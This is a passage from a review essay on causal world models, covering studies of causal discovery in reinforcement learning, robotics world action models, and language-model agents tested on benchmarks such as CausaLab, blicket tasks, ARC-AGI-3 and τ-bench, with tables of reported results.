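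Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that also have to learn the variables from images. They built environments with an adjustable number of variables, number of arrows between them and length of causal chains. They found that building structure and modularity into a model can help. This is weaker than evidence that causal models help, because a network can have separate modules without the right arrows between them.

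### When using every feature works better

The most direct challenge to causal prediction comes from tabular data about people. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they sorted the available features by whether they plausibly cause the outcome, then trained predictors in one setting and tested them in another. Predictors that used all the features were more accurate in both settings than those that used only the plausible causes. Using only these causes also didn't reduce the drop in accuracy when the setting changed.

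For example, suppose a predictor based on the causes of a disease is right 70% of the time in every hospital, while one based on a symptom is right 90% of the time in the hospital where it was trained. If a second hospital records the symptom less carefully, the symptom-based predictor's accuracy might fall to 80%, which is still better than 70%. It would do worse than the causal predictor only after a much larger change. If the second hospital gave everyone a drug that suppressed the symptom, for instance, the symptom-based predictor's accuracy might fall to 50%.

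The drug resembles a perfect intervention on the symptom, and the careless records resemble a mild soft one. Differences between regions or institutions are probably more like the careless records, but they may affect many mechanisms at once, including the one that produces the outcome. If that mechanism changes, a predictor based on causes isn't guaranteed to stay accurate either. Nastl and Hardt's results therefore don't refute the argument about single mechanisms, but they suggest that many shifts people face in practice are of a different kind. Their test also concerns the choice of features, and an agent with a full causal model could still use symptoms as evidence.

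*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* gives two reasons why causal methods often lose to plain training on realistic benchmarks. The available data may not show which features have a stable relation to the outcome, and the stable features may predict it poorly. In its example, skin cancer has two known causes and two symptoms. One symptom is known to behave differently in a new group of patients, and the other may or may not. Ignoring both symptoms is the cautious choice, but using the second would improve predictions if it hasn't changed.

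A few labelled examples from the new group can help decide. For linear prediction, the paper proves that the number needed is roughly

log(number of candidate predictors) / (difference in their errors)

up to a constant. Halving the difference doubles the number of examples. With fewer, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate. When the difference is large enough, the savings can be substantial, provided that there is plenty of data from the original group and its features aren't too different. Learning from the new group alone takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted excess error. With a good set of candidates, it can take a number proportional to d. For 20 features and an excess error of 0.01, that is the difference between 2,000 and 20, ignoring constants.

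In linear causal models, large shifts also create large differences between the candidates. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, when the agent has only a few new examples.

### Graphs that change with the situation

CDL learns one graph for all situations, which works poorly for some systems. Any two balls on a billiard table can collide, so a single graph needs arrows between all of them, even though most don't affect each other at any given moment. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) describes a model that builds a new graph at every time step.

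SPARTAN is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer predicts each object's next state by combining information from the other objects, and normally it can draw a little from all of them. SPARTAN instead switches each connection on or off, depending on the current state. It trains in two phases that follow each other automatically:

1. Learn to predict as accurately as a fully connected model.
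2. Remove as many connections as possible without losing that accuracy.

Information can also travel from one object to another through a third, so the method counts every path through the network.

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on a version of the video game Pong, a physics simulation called CREATE, and recordings of real traffic. They compared it with an ordinary transformer and, in the simulations, with a model that learns one fixed graph. In the table, "graph errors" is the average structural Hamming distance. For traffic, it measures disagreement with people's judgements about which vehicles matter, and they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

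| Model | Prediction error: Pong | CREATE | Traffic | Graph errors: Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 246.6 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 265.5 | 0.51 | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 11.36 | 277.4 | – | 5.42 | 8.77 | – |

SPARTAN's graphs were much more accurate, but under ordinary conditions its predictions were only slightly better than the transformer's in the simulations and no better in traffic. The fixed graph made predictions worse.

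The benefit was clearer when Lei and colleagues removed objects that had no effect on the one being predicted. Ideally, this would not change a model's error. In CREATE, it changed the transformer's error by 138% on average and the fixed-graph model's by 74%, while SPARTAN's changed less than either. In traffic, SPARTAN's error also changed less than that of an earlier model, which had been trained on data altered specifically to prevent this problem and whose error changed by 22%.

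They also changed the rules of the simulations, for example by adding gravity to Pong or making balls go down ladders instead of up, and showed each model five sequences from the changed environment. SPARTAN adapted better than the alternatives, including to new combinations of changes it had seen separately. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models adapted in different ways. SPARTAN had learned a short code for each environment during training, and it adapted by searching for a new code while the rest of the network stayed fixed. The transformer adapted by retraining its weights. Some of SPARTAN's advantage may therefore come from this compact way of adapting, not from its graph. Searching for a code is also more limited than retraining, because there may be no code for completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports.

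People supplied the outlines of the objects in the simulations and labels showing which training sequences came from the same environment. SPARTAN had to learn which objects each change affected, but not what the objects were.

### An agent that looks for changes in the graph

SPARTAN learns from recorded data, whereas the agent in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses its own interventions. In the paper's main example, pushing a door opens it only if the door is unlocked. The arrow from "push" to "open" therefore exists in only one of these contexts, and nobody tells the agent which contexts there are.

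The agent sorts states into a limited number of contexts and estimates the probability of each arrow in each context. It earns a reward for visiting states where those probabilities are uncertain. It then sets a variable to a new value and checks whether this affects the others. The method's theory assumes that a single graph learned from mixed data would contain every arrow that exists in any context.

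The main test used a simulated environment called Chemical, in which the variables form a fork or a chain. The researchers disturbed two, four or six of the variables with noise and measured how accurately each model predicted the resulting unfamiliar states.

| Model | Fork, 2 noisy variables | Fork, 6 noisy | Chain, 2 noisy | Chain, 6 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' agent | 63.2% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
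| FCDL, an earlier method with changing graphs | 57.8% | 47.7% | 50.7% | 48.1% |
| CDL | 35.6% | 42.2% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| "Oracle" | 33.9% | 42.5% | 34.6% | 42.9% |
| Dense network | 31.1% | 32.4% | 28.7% | 24.2% |

The "Oracle" is presumably a model that was given the correct fixed graph. If so, learning a more accurate graph would have helped CDL little, because even the Oracle scored far below the two methods whose graphs depend on the context. CDL still beat the dense network in every column, by 4 to 18 percentage points.

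The new agent's lead over FCDL is less convincing, because it was between 1 and 6 points while the new agent's results varied by 5 to 14 points between runs. With two noisy variables, removing the check by intervention lowered accuracy a great deal in the fork, to 48.3%, but only to 50.4% in the chain. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for context-dependent graphs than for this way of exploring.

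Better predictions also led to better decisions. In the fork with two noisy variables, the agent earned an average reward of 14.7, compared with 6.5 for the dense network. In a robot-arm task, the figures were 3.2 and 2.1. But the agent started with a list of variables and could set them directly, so it didn't have to learn how to identify variables or how to change them through its actions.

### Robots, and what "causal" means

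Several robotics papers from 2026 describe their models as causal. These *world action models* are large networks that predict both what a robot's camera will see next and what the robot should do. To predict the next image, they must attend to the whole scene, including things irrelevant to the task, such as a tablecloth when the robot is stacking blocks.

In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the parts of a scene that determine a demonstrator's actions from the rest. They prove that this is possible from demonstrations alone, without interventions, if the model uses as few connections as possible between hidden variables and actions. The result requires each action to depend on its causes in sufficiently varied ways, so it fails if, for example, an action depends only on the sum of two positions. It also guarantees only that the model recovers the relevant variables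 as a group, so the positions of two blocks could remain mixed together.

Cheng and colleagues added a new pathway to the pretrained model Cosmos 3 and encouraged it to concentrate on a few parts of the image. Average success on 17 simulated kitchen tasks rose from 24% to 43%. Opening a drawer improved from 25% to 70%, but four tasks got worse, including closing a toaster oven, which fell from 51% to 37%. The comparison model had the same training data and procedure but lacked both the new pathway and the pressure to concentrate, so the gain could come partly from the extra pathway itself.

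A further test suggests that the model had found the relevant parts of the image. On its four best tasks, it succeeded 71% of the time with the whole image, 60% with only the parts it had selected, and 25% with the same number of parts chosen at random. These tests included no deliberate change in conditions, so they don't show how well the method generalises. The model also learns only what causes a demonstrator to act, whereas an agent needs to predict the effects of its own actions in order to plan.

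*CAG-WAM* (2026) accounts for the effects of actions by representing the choice of an action as do(action = a), but the researchers drew the causal graph themselves rather than having the robot discover it.

*CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal" in a different sense. In machine learning, "causal attention" often means only that a network uses present and past inputs, not future ones. *CSWAM* applies this to a short history of camera images, described using features from V-JEPA 2.1, a network already trained on video. Its "causal semantic" model has no causal variables, causal graph or interventions.

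CSWAM nevertheless generalised far better than FastWAM, the model it extends. In one test, both models learned 50 two-armed tasks in tidy simulated scenes, then attempted them in scenes with randomised appearance. After pretraining on other robot data, CSWAM succeeded 45% of the time and FastWAM 10%. Without that pretraining, the success rates were 9% and 2%. The researchers also tested both models on a real robot, with 20 attempts at each task and level of difficulty.

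| What changed since training | Sorting toys: FastWAM | Sorting toys: CSWAM | Folding a towel: FastWAM | Folding a towel: CSWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings | 65% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Also the lighting and tabletop | 25% | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| Also the objects and containers | 10% | 75% | 0% | 10% |

These are some of the largest gains under changed conditions in the studies discussed here, and they were achieved without a causal model. A fair test of a causal method for robots therefore needs to give the non-causal model equally good visual features and the same history. Otherwise, gains from better vision could be wrongly attributed to causal knowledge.

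### When the gains appear

Across these experiments, the benefit of causal structure depends on what changes, how much data the learner has, and whether the graph suits the system.

| Condition | Gains appear | Gains shrink or vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Which mechanism changes | The cause's, as in the test by Bengio and colleagues | The effect's, where Le Priol and colleagues found that the reversed model can adapt faster |
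| Examples after the change | The first 10 to 20 | Many, after which both directions fit equally well |
| Training data | Few samples, many variables and few arrows, as Scherrer and colleagues found | About 1,000 samples, when average scores become similar but non-causal models can still fail badly |
| Kind of shift | Someone intervenes on an effect that a predictor relies on, or removes irrelevant objects | Ordinary differences between populations, as in Nastl and Hardt's tasks |
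| Kind of graph | One that changes with the situation, as in the tests by Lei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues | A fixed graph for a system whose connections come and go |

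## Can language-model agents find variables and test them on their own?

In most of the experiments described so far, people supplied the variables. A large language model might supply them instead, because its training text describes many. If asked what affects heart disease, it will probably list LDL and HDL separately, since doctors found out long ago that total cholesterol was a poor variable. That answer may be useful, but the model is reusing variables that experts chose, not discovering them.

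*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model could conclude that temperature affects a crystal's resonance frequency. It could recall the fact from a text, or it could measure crystals, form hypotheses and run experiments. Only the second works if nobody has written the answer down. Critics call models that can only recall such facts "causal parrots".

Researchers can keep a model from recalling the answer by inventing objects that no text describes, drawing the causal rules at random so that familiar names don't help, or showing only coloured squares with no names. The model can still recall how to experiment, since its training text also describes controlled trials. This kind of recall is acceptable because an agent should bring a general method to an unfamiliar system.

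### A laboratory with random laws

CausaLab is a simulated laboratory in which each trial has its own randomly generated causal model. The variables are properties of crystals, such as temperature and conductivity, and the crystals' resonance frequency. The agent gets two records of earlier measurements and a "manipulator" crystal whose properties it can adjust. It must then predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal in a reactor. The same causal model governs both crystals, but their properties have different values, so the agent can't just copy a frequency it has already seen.

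| What the agent knows from its instructions | What it has to find out |
|---|---|
| The name and value of each property | Which properties affect which |
| That all relations are linear and no arrows form a loop | The strength of each relation |
| Which control adjusts which property, one at a time | Which adjustments to make, and when to stop |
| That nobody can set the frequency directly | The frequency's own fixed base value |

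This is causal discovery with the variables and interventions supplied.

Each adjustment is a soft intervention that changes a property's base value, so the property's causes still affect it. Suppose one unit of temperature adds 2 to conductivity and 1 to frequency, and one unit of conductivity adds 3 to frequency. Raising the base value of temperature by 10 raises conductivity by 20 and frequency by 70. Raising the base value of conductivity by 10 raises frequency by 30 and does not change temperature. From the second test, the agent can infer that conductivity accounts for 60 of the 70 units in the first test, so the other 10 must come directly from temperature.

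The main tests have no noise, so if every property is adjustable, adjusting each one once is enough to work out the whole model. For a system of *k* variables, including the frequency, that takes *k* − 1 adjustments. The budget is 4(*k* − 1).

Yang and colleagues tested four models on up to 50 systems of each size. The table shows how often each model predicted the frequency correctly, followed by the average number of missing, extra or reversed arrows in its graph.

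| Variables | Average number of true arrows | GPT-5.2-high | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5, thinking | Qwen3.5, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 100%, 0.0 | 90%, 0.5 | 96%, 0.9 | 72%, 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 94%, 0.4 | 48%, 1.8 | 52%, 3.2 | 52%, 3.5 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 92%, 1.3 | 18%, 3.5 | 36%, 5.0 | 22%, 4.8 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 80%, 2.7 | 24%, 5.5 | 34%, 6.6 | 20%, 7.6 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 64%, 4.8 | 16%, 7.5 | 36%, 9.1 | 22%, 10.8 |

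With seven variables, the non-thinking version of Qwen3.5 made more errors than if it had drawn no arrows. GPT-5.2-high did much better but still got almost five arrows wrong. These scores probably understate what current agents can do, because OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2. The instructions also told the agents to derive the frequency equation by causal reasoning, not by fitting curves to data.

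Good predictions did not always come with a good graph. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-high different kinds of data about systems with six variables:

| Data | Correct predictions | Share of drawn arrows that were right | Share of true arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passive records | 92% | 100% | 32% |
| 5 passive records and up to 20 interventions | 80% | 89% | 78% |
| Up to 20 interventions only | 82% | 33% | 30% |

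In the first row, every arrow the agent drew was right, and it found all the arrows pointing to the frequency, though Yang and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the agent can predict without understanding the mechanism. The agent can see all the reactor crystal's other properties, so it can calculate the frequency without knowing how those properties affect each other. A harder transfer test would hide some of them, or require the agent to predict what would happen if someone adjusted one.

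In the third row, the agent usually predicted the frequency correctly, although most of the arrows it wrote down were wrong. In systems with four variables and at most three interventions, its predictions were always right, but its stated frequency equations were mostly wrong. It may have calculated its predictions in a way it didn't write down, so an agent's stated model is not always a reliable guide to the one it uses.

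When the agents failed, they usually still had experiments left. In the tests with four and five variables, successful and failed runs both used about half the experiments they were allowed, which was about twice as many as an ideal experimenter would need. The final hypotheses in failed runs often contradicted data that the agent had already collected. Making GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised its accuracy on four variables from 48% to 60%.

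Giving GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions helped more, raising its accuracy to 90%. But its graphs became slightly worse, so it seems to have used the results mainly to work out the frequency equation. Its accuracy fell to 24% when the relations were quadratic, and to 26–40% when a hidden disturbance could affect the frequency.

### Which objects start the machine?

Psychologists have studied a smaller discovery problem for more than 20 years. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it, and the participant must find out which objects are blickets. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them together. Adults tend to assume an OR rule even when the evidence favours AND, while young children are more open to both. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study also found the adult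 bias in language-model agents, which reliably inferred OR rules but failed on AND rules.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, renamed blickets "nexioms" so that neither people nor models could rely on what they already knew about them. Participants could test any combination of four objects and stop when they liked. They then had to identify the nexioms and choose between the two rules. The table shows how often they got both answers right.

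| Participant | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (51 for each rule) | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Each model had 24 trials per rule. All of them did worse on AND rules, as the adults did, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both kinds of rule. Samiei and colleagues defined "top" humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten that group. They emphasise that even strong models remained below it on AND rules.

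Samiei and colleagues think that AND rules take more tests because they leave more explanations open, but the number of tests depends on how the agent tests. Suppose there are four objects, and objects 1 and 2 are the nexioms. Under an OR rule, testing each object alone identifies the nexioms in four tests. Under an AND rule, those four tests all leave the machine off, and 11 sets of two or more objects are still possible. But an agent could instead test all the objects except one, leaving out a different object each time. Under an AND rule, the machine would then stay off only when object 1 or 2 was missing, so four of these tests would identify the nexioms. Trying both kinds of test takes at most eight tests, whichever rule is true.

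Adults who solved the AND problem ran 11.2 tests on average, and GPT-5 ran 10.4 when it succeeded. The average for all adults was 9.6, which implies that those who failed stopped after about six. Humans therefore seem to share the tendency of the agents in CausaLab to stop too early.

Another possible weakness is confirmation bias, a preference for tests that fit one's current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the blicket task to measure this by comparing how many of a model's tests fit its guess with how many don't. Over 45 turns, the model alternates between stating its guess and testing a set of objects.

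Children seem to keep exploring after they get a result. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), they lit up a virtual machine in less than 30 seconds and then went on exploring.

Even so, the blicket task leaves little to discover. The four objects are separate and named, and every test does exactly what the participant intended. At the start there are only 32 hypotheses, one for each combination of a rule and a set of nexioms.

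### Games without instructions

Video games can leave much more for the agent to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based games in which the agent can learn the rules and the objective only by playing. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent has to work out which cells belong together, what its actions move and what counts as winning. For example, if four blue cells always move together when the agent presses a key, it could reasonably treat them as one object. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

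The score rewards efficient play as well as success. As *Schema* (2026) explains, credit for a level depends on

(actions a first-time human player needed ÷ actions the agent needed)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and an agent's score for a game can't exceed the share of the game it completes.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026, partly because developers changed how the models kept track of earlier moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six.

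| System | Date reported | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard, in which the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs, winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition | December 2026 | Competition entry that can run offline | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Provider adapter | 100% |

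The first score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the second from an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. The other two come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Under the scoring formula, a result near 100% means that the agent finished almost every level about as efficiently as people playing for the first time.

This is the best evidence here that language-model agents can find useful variables that nobody named for them, but they do so in worlds that people designed to be learnable, with clean images and consistent rules. By contrast, a robot's camera gives it noisy images, and its movements have side effects. We also can't tell from the score which variables an agent found. To play well, an agent may need only to predict accurately what each action does next, without a causal graph, as with the agents in the theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues.

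*DiG-bench* (2026) compares how agents play text-based games with and without being given the rules, which can help separate poor discovery from poor planning. The prompt in *VISTA* (2026) tells the agent to write down a short, revisable model of the game, state what it expects before each move, and then list every visible change, expected or not. This makes evidence against a hypothesis harder to overlook, although CausaLab suggests that the model an agent writes down may not match the one it uses.

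### A language model proposes, a statistical test decides

Some systems use a language model to suggest variables and leave the causal conclusions to a statistical method. An early example is COAT, which Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Discovery of the Hidden World with Large Language Models* (2024). It starts with unstructured data, such as written reviews, and an outcome to explain, such as the rating. For hotel reviews, the loop would work like this:

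1. Show the language model some reviews with high and low ratings, and ask what might explain the difference. It suggests "cleanliness" and "dirty towels", with instructions for scoring each.
2. Have a language model score every review on both.
3. Run a causal discovery algorithm on the scores. If towels reveal nothing more about the rating once cleanliness is known, drop them.
4. Find the reviews whose ratings the remaining variables explain worst. These might be complaints about spotless hotels.
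5. Show those reviews to the language model and ask what is missing. It suggests "noise", and the loop starts again.

The fourth step lets the system detect a missing variable, which most causal discovery methods cannot do. The household planner CausGround does something similar with images when it compares successful and failed actions.

The statistical test can reject bad variables, but it can't add good ones that the language model missed. The model's measurements can also be biased. It may score a hotel as dirty because a review sounds angry, in which case the guest's overall opinion affects the "cleanliness" score and not the other way round. And because the reviews are observational data, some causal arrows may remain undetermined no matter how many reviews the system reads.

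In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that language models should not supply arrows, directions, prior probabilities or constraints to a discovery algorithm, because nobody could then tell whether an arrow in the graph came from the data, a common belief in the training text or a hallucination. In their online platform, causal-learn+, an agent helps inspect the data, suggests how to prepare them, explains which algorithms might suit them and interprets the result. The user approves each important choice, and no language model helps calculate the graph.

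Zheng and colleagues' example uses nearly 20,000 responses to a 50-question personality questionnaire. An algorithm groups the answers under hidden variables, and the agent may then remark that one group resembles conscientiousness. This reverses COAT's order, because the algorithm finds the variable and the language model only suggests a name for it. But psychologists had written ten questions for each of five traits, so they had already largely chosen the variables. Zheng and colleagues use the example to show what an agent could contribute, but don't measure whether it improves the analysis.

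Their warning is strongest where the data can't distinguish between causal hypotheses. For example, passive Gaussian data on two variables can't contradict whichever causal direction a language model proposes. If an agent can run an experiment, the source of the hypothesis matters less, because the experiment can refute a wrong one. Their solution also requires a human to approve each step, so an agent working alone can't use it.

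### When a causal model changes what the agent does

An agent with a correct causal model may still ignore it. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies agents that work with several connected components, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. Its method, CausalCompose, records what each component does and which changes follow in other components, then connects those that appear to affect each other. Before each action, it checks whether the necessary conditions hold and predicts the consequences. It revises actions that seem likely to fail and, after acting, compares the prediction with what happened.

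Song and Cai prove that the chance of missing any true connection is at most

(number of true connections) × e^(−*Nqr*)

Here *N* is the number of tests of the least-tested connection, *q* is the minimum chance that a test carries out the intended action, and *r* is the minimum chance of detecting its effect. With ten connections, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, 14 tests of each connection are enough to keep this risk below 5%. But the rule in the proof accepts a connection after a single positive result, so the guarantee doesn't cover false connections.

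The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed. τ-bench simulates customer service with software tools, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text.

| What the agent uses | τ-bench, retail | τ-bench, airline | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of the environment | 38.1% | 18.2% | 41.8% |
| A model of which events follow which | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| The true causal graph | 52.4% | 23.8% | 42.5% |
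| CausalCompose | 54.9% | 39.1% | 49.6% |

CausalCompose scored 17 and 21 percentage points higher than using no model in the two customer-service settings, where one system's state often determines what another will allow, and 8 points higher in ALFWorld's household tasks. The true graph alone helped much less in two of the three settings, and it added less than a point in ALFWorld.

In a separate test on τ-bench, agents given the true causal graph completed 45% of tasks. When the prompt also highlighted the current goal, agents with the same graph completed 75%. For agents with a graph learned from data, highlighting the goal raised the completion rate from 45% to 60%. The agents seem to have had relevant causal information in their instructions but failed to use it until the prompt connected it to the current decision.

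A highlighted goal might also help an agent that has no causal graph, so we can't credit the whole gain to better use of the graph. Song and Cai describe their results as targeted comparisons and give no confidence intervals, and the percentages in the highlighting test could come from as few as 20 tasks. CausalCompose also had to learn whether payment affects delivery, but it didn't have to identify payment and delivery as separate components of the shop, because these were given in advance.
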